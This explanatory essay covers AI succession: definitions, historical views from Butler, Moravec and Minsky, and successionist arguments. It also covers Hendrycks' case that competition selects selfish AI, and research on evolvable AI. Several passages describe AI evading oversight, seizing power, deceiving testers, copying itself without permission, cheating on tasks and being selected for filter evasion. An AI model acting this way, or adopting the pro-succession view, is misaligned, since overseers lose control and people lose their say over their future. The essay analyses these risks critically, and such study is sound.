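# Will machines succeed humanity, and how does market selection shape AI?

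## What would it mean for machines to succeed humanity?

Succession by artificial intelligence (AI) means that machines replace humans as the main agents determining the future, whether or not humans survive. By 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler was predicting that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", as *The Selfish Machine?* by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich recounts. Later writers have repeated the prediction, some as a warning and some as a hope. More recently, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armies will cause this by favouring AI systems that displace people.

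The definition depends on who sets the goals. Humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting them, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts it, even when people believed their goals came from a divine order. The word "chiefly" makes succession a matter of degree. Software already sets prices and routes traffic, and nobody calls that succession, because people chose the purpose and can withdraw the software. How much would have to change to count as succession is a matter of judgement, and historians might struggle to date it even afterwards.

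### Extinction, job loss and enhancement

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human extinction in the strict biological sense, which means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The collapse of civilisation would fall well short of that, because people live scattered across the planet, some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure, and some could adapt after today's institutions had gone. Extinction would require a further mechanism to kill the survivors.

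Succession and extinction can each happen without the other. Humans might live for thousands of years under machines that make every large decision. Alternatively, an engineered virus might kill everyone, and the power stations might fail some weeks later, leaving no machine running to take over.

Job loss is also distinct from succession. Suppose machines do every paid job in a country, but its citizens own the machines, elect the government and can order any system to shut down. Those citizens have no employment, but they still make the decisions. People could also keep their jobs in a world whose direction AI systems set. Job loss may still lead towards succession. In what some writers call gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as institutions come to need them less. Hendrycks treats automation as an indicator that selection favours AI systems over humans. Employment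 figures are therefore evidence about one possible path to succession, but a poor measure of how far a society has moved along it.

The border with human enhancement is harder to draw. A person with a better memory or a longer life is still the one who decides, so enhancement alone is not succession. But some people hope to merge with machines or to copy their minds into computers (whole brain emulation). Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes this hope from the wish to build wholly new machines that displace us. Mind-copying would continue the human line in an altered form, whereas the new machines would have no evolutionary relation to us. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises, but does not settle, the question of whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations kept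 running. The answer depends on whether a copy of a mind counts as the person.

Torres, who opposes both projects, doubts that the difference would matter much to everyone else. On this view, enhanced "posthumans" would have no use for ordinary humans, who would still consume resources, so ordinary humans would soon die out. This follows only if posthumans would keep nothing they had no use for.

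### Handoff, seizure and competition

In a handoff, humans deliberately transfer important decisions to AI systems. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a version that some people in San Francisco regard as a good outcome, in which humanity survives but "entrusts the direction of its future to AI". The AI would be a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and people would first satisfy themselves that it was benevolent. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) rejects this aim, while Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that every alternative to this is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

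Machines could succeed humanity by seizing power without human consent. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and lists the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans among the conditions for them. If a group of humans used AI to overthrow a government, that would be a coup, and it would become succession only if the group were no longer giving the orders.

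Displacement by competition happens step by step, without a grand decision or an attack. A company lets an AI system write its advertisements, later lets it plan whole campaigns, and then gives it control of the budget, because rivals that have done so have lower costs. The company could reverse any of these steps, but it would lose business.

One of these routes can lead to another. A laboratory that fears a rival may hand over decisions sooner than it would like, and a system that already manages budgets and staff is better placed to seize more control. But the evidence for each route would differ. A handoff should show up in plans and votes, preparations for a seizure in how systems behave when they have a chance to escape oversight, and displacement in ordinary adoption statistics. A test that finds no sign of rebellion in a model therefore gives little reassurance about displacement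 by competition.

### Forecasts, mechanisms and value judgements

Disputes about AI often confuse three questions about succession: whether it will happen, which is a matter of forecasting; what would drive it, which is a matter of mechanism; and whether to welcome it, which is a matter of value. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, says the dispute over AI as protector or successor involves "opposing forecasts and evaluations". For example, four of the speakers expected AI to carry life that began on Earth, and a human legacy with it, beyond the planet. That forecast doesn't settle whether such a legacy would be worth much without any people.

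Successionism is the view that succession by AI would be good, or that people should bring it about. Its adherents often call AI both a rightful heir, which is a value judgement, and the next step in evolution, which sounds like a prediction. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* anticipates ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Even if succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to approve of it, and many people who expect it do not want it.

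One of them works at a large AI laboratory. He told Teslo that once superintelligence exists, which he thought nobody could now prevent, he saw no option other than permanent rule by an AI. He added that this was "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everyone dying. So he accepted the forecast but rejected the value judgement, and he distinguished succession from extinction. His opinion is weak evidence for the forecast because, as Teslo points out, closeness to a technology does not correlate very well with skill at predicting its effects on society.

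### Natural selection without biology

The competition route borrows its mechanism from biology. Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and multiply at different rates because of those traits. Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, extracted from Darwin's theory what he called its "logical skeleton", in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited summary. It has three conditions:

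- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents. Lewontin's 1970 wording is narrower, and requires a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations.
- Differential success: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.

The process stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If all members are identical, it makes no difference which of them multiply. If offspring do not resemble their parents, whatever helped the parents is lost in the next generation. If every variant multiplies equally fast, only chance can shift their proportions. In a 1985 version of the conditions, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called them necessary and together sufficient, and wrote that any trait that meets them "may be expected to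 evolve".

None of this involves genes. Hendrycks likewise points out that the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's frequency changes over time, contains no biology and requires only that each generation be similar to the one before, not an exact copy.

Fitness here is the rate at which people or machines copy something or keep it in use, whatever its merit. A lineage is an AI system and the versions and copies derived from it. The table shows what Lewontin's conditions could mean for AI models, for prompts (the written instructions users and developers give a model) and for the firms that make or use AI.

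| | AI models | Prompts | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Models differ in training data, skills and behaviour | Prompts differ in wording, and in the limits they place on the model | Firms differ in products, and in how much they delegate to AI |
| Heredity | Developers adapt an earlier model, or reuse its design and data | Users copy a prompt that worked and edit it | Firms keep their routines from year to year, and rivals imitate them |
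| Differential success | Some models gain users and successors; developers retire others | Some prompts spread through thousands of applications; users delete others | Some firms grow and attract investment; others close |

Heredity is the condition that AI development fits least closely. Hendrycks counts it as present even when developers train a new model from scratch, as long as they reuse an older model's architecture, datasets or training environments. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions, but they list several ways it differs from the textbook case in biology. Companies take features from their rivals' products, which tangles the lines of descent. Engineers may replace a whole design at once, while biological evolution mostly moves by small changes. It is also unclear whether most of the variation would come from copying errors or from deliberate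 changes by designers.

Their most important observation is that Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. A dog breeder's kennel meets them as fully as a jungle does. Showing that AI systems undergo natural selection in this minimal sense therefore does not show which traits will spread.

The number of running copies may also be a poor measure of which lineage of models is spreading, because a company can start a million copies of a model in the morning and stop them all by evening. Ranking lineages by number of users, or by how many later models developers derive from them, can give a different result.

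### Selection by markets

Market selection is the process by which sales, profit and investment determine which firms, products or AI systems persist and multiply. Boudry and Friederich describe it in Lewontin's terms. There is variation because many products compete for customers, and heredity because most new products descend from earlier ones. There is differential success because customers buy some products and ignore others, so some product lines flourish while others die out.

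Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of this process. Google's Chrome offered tabs, pop-up blocking and extensions, and more and more users downloaded it. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a different advantage, because certain websites required it and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. This raised its fitness without making it a better browser. As web technology advanced, Internet Explorer fell behind and lost users, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft's next browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Tracing browsers by lineage shows Chrome's technology spreading into a rival's products, which a count by company would show only as Microsoft replacing its own product.

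### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that an AI system exists in two types, A and B, and that one copy in ten is of type B. In every round of copying, type B multiplies 5% faster than type A. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds of B to A, the number of B copies divided by the number of A copies. The odds begin at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by 1.05:

odds after *n* rounds = (1/9) × 1.05ⁿ

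Type B has a majority once the odds exceed 1, which requires 1.05ⁿ to exceed 9. After 45 rounds, 1.05ⁿ is about 8.99 and B's share is just under half. After 46 rounds, it is about 9.43 and B's share is 51%. The change looks slow at first, with B at 10.4% after one round and 23% after twenty, but by round 100 B makes up about 94% of all copies.

Type A doesn't have to shrink for this to happen. If A doubles every round and B grows by a factor of 2.1, the ratio of their growth factors is still 1.05, so A loses its majority in the same round even though its numbers rise throughout. The size of the advantage affects only the timing. With an advantage of 1% instead of 5%, B needs 221 rounds. The 46 rounds take about a month and a half at one round a day, or 46 years at one round a year.

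The calculation does not depend on what type B does. B could be an assistant that is more honest than A, one that flatters its users, a system that replaces workers, or one that helps them keep their jobs. The calculation also does not specify who or what sets the 5% rate. Customers might set it through their purchases, a developer by choosing which version to release, a regulator through its licences, or self-copying programs with no human involved. Whoever sets the rate may be able to change it. If a regulator banned new copies of B after round 20 while A went on multiplying, B's share would fall from 23%. The calculation therefore assumes that B's advantage stays constant for 46 rounds, which would need evidence for real AI systems.

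In late 2026, AI systems also help produce their successors. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, were already automating software tasks of several hours in 2025. Agents now do long tasks routinely, and AI writes much of the code at the leading laboratories. It is harder for outsiders to tell how much of the work of developing each new model is done without people. Mowshowitz reports that the research organisation Apollo Research wants governments to obtain regular reports on this.

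## Why are machines called humanity's descendants?

Writers who call machines our descendants mean that people pass something on to machines, much as parents do to their children, but they disagree about what it is. The answer matters because some of these writers conclude that machines should inherit the future from us, as children inherit from their parents.

### Butler's two accounts of machines

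Samuel Butler obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, and was soon writing about it for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. In June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, in which he proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. He traced all machines back to the lever and suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

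He also proposed a mechanism, in which usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People improve the machines that serve them and drop the rest. In a footnote he called this "human selection", and thought it quicker than natural selection but more prone to mistakes. His example was the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been broad and flat so that the bowl could rest on a table, and had since shrunk to a useless remnant.

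Butler argued that through this process people were creating their own successors, though he gave no date. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and machines would treat them kindly because they would still need people. He praised the coming machines as free from greed, jealousy and guilt, then called for the destruction of every machine in existence. If people replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that would prove they were already slaves. The letter is partly a joke, so its confident tone is poor evidence for the forecast. But Butler had seen that machines could come to dominate people through a long series of useful improvements, without anyone intending it.

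Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*), Butler rejected the idea, calling it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He argued that a machine is an extra limb. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can share. People keep the limbs that prove useful and pass them on to the next generation. In this sense people descend from their machines, and Butler called them "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". Machines cannot succeed us on this account, because they have no lineage of their own. Butler saw a division between rich and poor instead, since the rich can attach far more limbs.

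Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* includes both accounts. The gloomier one appears in *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by an invented author who fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine. He argues that consciousness arose on an Earth that was once a hot, lifeless ball, so machines could still develop it even though they have little now. He would destroy the more advanced machines while people still can, and he doubts that it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense.

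Some reviewers took these chapters as mockery of Darwin. Butler denied this in a preface and hinted that his target was a different book, which he saw as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". So it is uncertain how far he believed in his own analogy.

### Culture as a second line of inheritance

By the 1980s some scientists meant the comparison literally. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that machines would equal humans within forty years. He called machines "artificial progeny" because, he argued, humans have two forms of heredity. Biological heredity passes through DNA, and cultural heredity passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, more recently, machines.

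So far, culture has depended on human bodies to carry it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, build and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA will be "out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover. The machines would descend from us only through culture.

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, added an estimate of when desk computers would match the brain's computing power. He compared the nerve circuits in the human retina with computer programs that did similar work, and concluded that matching the retina would take a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. Desk computers then did about a million, a ten-millionth of that. Computers had been improving about a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate the gap would close in about 47 years, around 2038.

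Moravec expected robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile by 2010, robots that learned like small mammals by 2020, robots perhaps as smart as monkeys by 2030, and robots that reasoned by 2040. He thought that after 2050 machines could replace people in every essential task. Industry could then move into space, leaving the Earth to humans as a subsidised nature reserve. He regarded this as natural and wrote of a "worthy successor".

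By 2010, no general-purpose robot was cooking dinner in ordinary homes, so Moravec's timetable was wrong. He expected machines to master seeing and moving first, and reasoning later. Language models instead learned to reason from written text, without bodies. His theory that machines are humanity's cultural descendants has held up better, because a system trained on human writing is a clearer case of cultural heredity than the kitchen robots he had in mind.

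In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990), a physicist and a lawyer, put more weight on economic incentives. They expected that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve by themselves, and they thought these incentives made this unavoidable. One of their examples came from a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and use some of it to copy themselves. The study concluded that 100 tonnes of equipment would be enough to start.

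Farmer and Belin also explained why such organisms would change so fast. Designed organisms would pass on acquired traits, as culture does when people teach their children what they have learned. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed that animals do this too, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. An engineer who sees that a longer neck would help can write it into the next version of a designed organism, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. At first people would edit the designs for commercial reasons, as car makers do with blueprints. More intelligent machines could later edit their own.

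Humans might thus become "the first species to create its own successor". Farmer and Belin thought the successors could turn out malevolent or far wiser than us, depending on how people shaped them at the start. They found self-reproducing weapons particularly frightening. They imagined a good outcome as bittersweet, as it is for parents whose brilliant children have become strangers to them. They considered it shallow to reject artificial life without deeper thought, since no species has lasted forever.

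### Must a successor reproduce without help?

Bodmer (2022), in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, recalls a meeting at which three scientists tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. They were Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinning geneticist, and Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research. Walter Bodmer, also a geneticist, worked under Lederberg at Stanford. He gives neither a date for the meeting nor the scientists' reasons, so his account shows only that the idea had eminent supporters in genetics and AI research.

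He was not persuaded. He argues that evolution by natural selection requires replication, which is different from a program improving itself, and that computers cannot succeed humans until they can replicate entirely without human intervention and keep getting better at it.

Butler answered this objection in *Erewhon* by noting that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Farmer and Belin similarly noted that computer viruses need people to write them, but that many natural organisms also cannot exist without other organisms. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection likewise do not specify who makes the copies. Bodmer's requirement is therefore too strict for competition among AI systems, where firms can do the copying.

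The objection that machines need people to reproduce has more force against the idea that machines could outlast or defy people. Software is easy to copy, and in 1988 a self-copying program brought computers at many American universities to a standstill. But chips come from factories that people run, using materials and electricity that other people supply. If everyone died tomorrow, the machines would soon stop. While people are alive, they could in principle refuse to build more.

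### Children, or ourselves in another form

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) started from medicine, where surgeons already replaced some worn-out organs. He argued that people would later attach devices to their brains, and eventually replace every part of the brain using nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom. Each new part would need to have the same important effects on the other parts as the old one, but would not need to copy its every detail.

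He thought the amount to be stored was surprisingly small. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people retain no more than about two bits a second over any long period. At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day for a hundred years would come to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

People who went through all this would have turned themselves into machines, so Minsky saw little sense in separating "us" from "them". He thought evolution had entered a phase of "unnatural selection", in which designers could pursue explicit goals. He said robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children." He did not want what evolution had produced over so long to go to waste.

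That answer blurs the distinction Torres draws between enhancing people and building new machines. Someone who replaces their brain piece by piece is still the same person, if the procedure works, rather than a child. The new minds that Minsky also expected people to design could be children, but they could also replace the people who made them. Moravec left the same question open, writing that humanity would have produced a successor or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view.

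Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI systems through rewards), is one of the best-known scientists who compare AIs to children. He considers succession inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people can still choose whether to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them, or see them as strangers and be horrified. He also compared guiding AI to raising a child, whom parents can teach good principles without planning the child's whole life.

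Parents, however, have help that AI developers may lack. Children have evolved to become attached to other people. They spend years too weak to do much damage, and then join a society of equals who can restrain them. AI developers have to produce that attachment through training, and a very capable system might never go through a weak stage or live among equals.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that, over a long enough time, our biological descendants would also come to differ greatly from us, in their values as well as their bodies. In his view, much of the fear of AI is fear of change that would have come anyway, and that AI would mostly speed up. He acknowledges that the results would be uncomfortable. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of copied human minds in which competition favours those willing to work almost all the time.

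Genetics gives his argument some support. A child gets half its DNA from each parent, so an ancestor's share halves, on average, with each generation. After ten generations, or about three hundred years, that share is (1/2)¹⁰, roughly a tenth of one percent, and few people feel much loyalty to a relative that distant.

Difference alone is therefore a weak objection to machine successors, but the speed of change is a stronger one. Fast change would affect people who are already alive and have their own plans, and it would leave each generation less time to argue with the next and undo some of its mistakes. Even if our great-great-grandchildren would have been strange to us anyway, that doesn't justify hurrying the change.

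### Four meanings of "descendant"

Calling machines humanity's "descendants" can mean that people made them, that they are copies of human minds, that they learned from human culture, or that they share human values. These meanings support very different claims to an inheritance.

AI systems are humanity's descendants in the sense that people made them, but so are bridges and landmines, and nobody thinks a bridge is entitled to inherit from its builder. Making something does not oblige people to step aside for it, though they may have duties towards it if it turns out to have interests of its own.

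A copied human mind would have the best claim to be humanity's descendant, although "inherit" would hardly be the right word, because a person who moved into a computer would arguably still own their property. None of today's widely used AI systems was made by copying a mind. A language model learns from what people have written, which records only a small part of what goes on in their heads, so it can imitate a novelist's style without reproducing the novelist's mind.

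Present systems fit the cultural meaning much better, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. The fit is incomplete, because developers also use text from other models and exercises that a program grades. Learning from a culture also does not by itself entitle a machine to inherit from humanity, just as a stranger who knows a family well from reading its letters does not inherit its house. Cultural descent does mean that some of what we care about could survive us. Someone who wants mathematics or music to continue has reason to be glad of that, but could reasonably prefer a future that also has people to enjoy them.

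Shared values come closest to justifying an inheritance. People sometimes leave a farm or a business to someone outside the family who will run it as they would have. But the heir's claim comes from the owner's decision, and the owner can change the will. Today's AI systems only partly share human values. Developers train them to be honest and helpful, and in ordinary use they often are, but they also sometimes cheat on the tasks people give them. Nobody has a reliable way to find out what such a system would do with far more power.

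Justifying succession by shared values raises a further difficulty. Most people want their children and grandchildren to have a future, and a machine that fully shared that wish would not push them out of the way. The AI with the best claim to succeed humanity would therefore be the least likely to take over uninvited.

### Gradual change and replacement

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she compares to the one people have for their families. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but her objection does not rely on any theory of who deserves to inherit.

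Panickssery does accept very large changes if they come gradually, with each generation arising from the one before and endorsing the next. She sees the evolution of humans from apes this way, since no generation was swept aside at any particular moment. She contrasts this with an imaginary case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees' line has ended, however admirable the llamas may be, and she thinks AI succession would resemble this case.

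The most serious reply questions both endorsement and descent. No ape endorsed the evolution of humans, so Panickssery's own example does not meet her condition. Even if each generation approves of the next, the first might have hated the last. Many adults are glad to hold opinions that would have appalled them at fifteen, so approval can change along with the values it is supposed to check. Adoptive parents also regard a child as their own without any genetic link. If upbringing can make someone part of a family, an AI that learned from human writing is not so obviously unrelated to us as a llama is. If machines took on a larger role over many generations, and each generation freely approved of the machines it had helped to bring up, the result would look a lot like the kind of change that Panickssery accepts.

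She partly accepts this herself. If a computer could simulate her family and their descendants at great speed, with every life in between fully lived, she thinks she might accept the beings who emerged at the end. She might even agree to edit her own genes one at a time until she matched a remote descendant, provided she could reflect on each step. She therefore doesn't treat biology as an absolute requirement, but she insists that every generation's lives matter for their own sake, whatever they lead to.

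The comparison with adoption does not answer that part of her objection, because parents who adopt do not have to get rid of the children they already have. The comparison counts against the idea that only genes can make a descendant, but it does not justify displacing people without their consent.

Agreement is also hard to infer from a series of small steps. A company that hands its budget to an AI system to keep up with rivals has accepted that step, but it has not endorsed where the steps lead. If most firms adopt AI under this pressure, the process could be as gradual as the evolution of the apes and still leave humans in the position chimpanzees are in now.

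## Why might competition favour AIs that displace people?

Firms that hand work to AI systems usually do so for ordinary reasons, such as cost. Hendrycks, of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues that competition nevertheless pushes all these separate decisions in one direction. His argument has four premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differential success.
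2. Competition pushes firms and armies to hand over decisions to AI systems, which weakens human control over the systems that come next.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, which spreads a system at others' expense.
4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism between organisms, such as kinship and reciprocity, may not cover humans once AI systems far surpass them.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future. "Selfish" here describes behaviour, not motives. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. This helps the lions spread their genes, though they don't plan it, and an AI system could likewise spread at people's expense without intending to.

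### Variation and heredity

Hendrycks imagines a world with almost no variation among AI systems, in which one trustworthy laboratory works out how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. That laboratory's intentions would shape almost every system. He thinks this is unlikely, because AI improves gradually in many places at once and because armies, companies and individuals want different things from it.

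He also compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in a firm's daily work that removing it would be painful. The firm will probably keep the entangled system longer, though a system that is hard to remove can still lose to a competitor, as Internet Explorer did to Chrome. Difficulty of removal spreads only if newer systems share the design that caused it.

### Handing over decisions

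Hendrycks expects people to check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and firms drop them. They then give the system vaguer goals and may even let it hire and fire people.

He also expects some firms to loosen the rules they give their systems. One firm might tell its system not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its own not to get caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. Armies would face similar pressure if waiting for human approval made them lose battles.

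Competition favours AIs that displace people only if delegating work to them remains profitable after the costs of errors, lawsuits and lost customers. It also depends on rivals being unable to agree to limit delegation, and on governments not forcing them to.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities their developers had not expected. Developers clearly gave up transparency for performance, but it is less clear that they gave up safety, since Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess.

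Speed is another reason to delegate. Hendrycks assumes that computer chips work a million times faster than neurons, which would give an AI the equivalent of eleven days to think every second. The comparison is crude, because a language model needs an enormous number of chip operations to write one word. Even so, a person who had to approve every decision would be the slowest part of many businesses.

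### The advantage of selfish behaviour

In biology, altruism means helping others to multiply at a cost to oneself. A short calculation shows why it is fragile. Suppose altruists make up a share *p* of a population, and each pays a cost *c* to give a benefit *b* to whichever individual it happens to meet. On average:

altruist's payoff = *pb* − *c*

selfish individual's payoff = *pb*

A selfish individual receives *c* more than an altruist, however many altruists there are, so selfishness spreads. If *b* is greater than *c*, this selection leaves everyone worse off, because each member of a wholly selfish population receives nothing, whereas each would receive *b* − *c* if all were altruists. Hendrycks concludes that unrestrained evolution would be bad for AI systems as well as for people.

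He defines selfishness broadly. An AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has, he writes, often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also calls systems selfish if they help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. If selfishness includes automation, the premise is easy to accept, because customers pay for automation. But this does not show that deception or power-seeking will spread. Those behaviours would spread only if they made people more likely to keep or copy a system, despite efforts to catch them.

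Hendrycks argues that competition might favour deceptive AI systems. People reward a system for saying what they believe is true, so one that repeats their mistakes can do better than one that corrects them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that companies, regulators and customers mostly select for obedient and helpful systems.

### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Altruism can survive if its benefits go mainly to relatives or to others who help in return. Hendrycks considers several ways this happens in nature and argues that none would reliably protect people.

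In kin selection, organisms help relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule gives the condition for such help to spread:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *r* is relatedness, which is one half for full siblings, so kin selection favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Between humans and AI systems *r* is roughly zero, so kin selection would not favour an AI system helping us at a loss to itself, however much we gained. Between two exact copies of an AI system *r* is 1, so kin selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. It would therefore lead AI systems to favour their own copies over us.

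Reciprocity depends on what each side can offer. People often cooperate with each other because they hope to gain a favour in return or a good reputation, but rarely with ravens, which can offer them little. Hendrycks expects AI systems far more capable than people to gain as little from cooperating with us. This assumes that they no longer need people to make their chips and supply their electricity.

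Group selection would help us only if mixed groups of humans and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone. It can also make relations between groups worse. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but are vicious towards other troops.

More intelligent AI systems might become more moral, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. A powerful AI that sought to maximise pleasure, for instance, might replace people with machines that use less space and energy.

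But dogs are friendly to people without being our kin, largely because people chose to breed the friendly ones. The failure of altruism to evolve naturally in AIs would therefore matter most if people no longer chose which AI systems to copy.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, centres its warning on who controls how AI systems reproduce. It discusses systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the breeder setting, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem setting, AI systems compete in an open environment, whatever spreads best becomes common, and human control erodes.

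AI researchers already breed prompts and programs. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts by repeatedly varying them and selecting among them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. AutoML-Zero did the same with short programs, starting from basic mathematical operations, and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

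The Darwin Gödel Machine breeds coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version. Since the agents' skill is programming, better agents are also better at producing their successors. Humans still set the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, so this remains a breeder setting, though Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving towards the ecosystem setting.

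Some cases are harder to classify. A company might train a model to be docile and then publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can copy and alter it. Users might then select versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will find the distinction hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

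### Parasites in a computer's memory

The best evidence about ecosystem settings comes from digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. More than thirty years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray designed a virtual world called Tierra, where these programs competed for memory and processing time. Copying errors produced variation. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was to replicate quickly, so the programs became shorter and had fewer instructions to copy.

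Some programs then lost the ability to copy themselves and ran other programs' copying instructions instead. Ray had not designed these parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that their hosts evolved resistance and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Cooperation also appeared, and The Brighter Side of News reports that cheats later invaded the cooperating programs.

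Avida, a later system, gives researchers more control. It keeps each program in its own protected memory and can reward programs for solving logic problems. When hosts and parasites evolved together in Avida, their conflict repeatedly produced more complex functions.

These experiments show that parasitism can arise without biology, intelligence or a designer who wants it. They are weaker evidence about commercial AI, because nobody in Tierra was trying to remove the parasites. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) is a closer comparison because it puts language-model agents under selection.

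### Borrowing abilities

Evolution could also be much faster in AI than in Tierra, where it had to wait for useful copying errors. Bacteria have a quicker method called horizontal gene transfer, in which one lineage acquires a gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, that a quite different lineage has already evolved. Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could similarly work out what it needs to survive and replicate, find suitable code on the internet, and add that code to itself.

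They also compare this to cancer, which reuses developmental programs already in the body's genome. Reuse lets both cancers and AI systems gain a complicated function without slowly evolving it from scratch. An AI system would still have to make the borrowed code work, and its copies would have to inherit it. AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, the advantage Farmer and Belin described in 1990.

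### Selecting for ability

Müller and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that human control could fail even in a breeder setting. They start with livestock, which farmers control by deciding which animals reproduce. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool. Neither trait helps an animal escape or choose its own mate, so farmers can keep selecting for these traits indefinitely without weakening their control.

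AI developers select for cognitive ability, which they measure with standard tests called benchmarks. Müller and colleagues think that humans can control other species partly because humans are more intelligent. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they warn that selecting for ability would be "closing the very gap that enables human control". A sufficiently able system might deceive its testers or copy itself without permission. People would still choose which systems to keep, but they could no longer trust the information they used to choose.

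The argument assumes that ability and controllability are correlated traits, so that selecting for one also changes the other. Suppose that, among the candidate versions of a model, each extra point of ability goes with a change of *k* points in controllability. If developers select only for ability, and raise it by *S* points in each generation, then roughly:

change in controllability per generation = *k* × *S*

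For milk yield, *k* is close to zero, but Müller and colleagues in effect argue that it is negative for AI. If *k* were −0.1 and *S* were 5, controllability would fall by ten points in twenty generations. If *k* were positive, the same selection would make AI easier to control.

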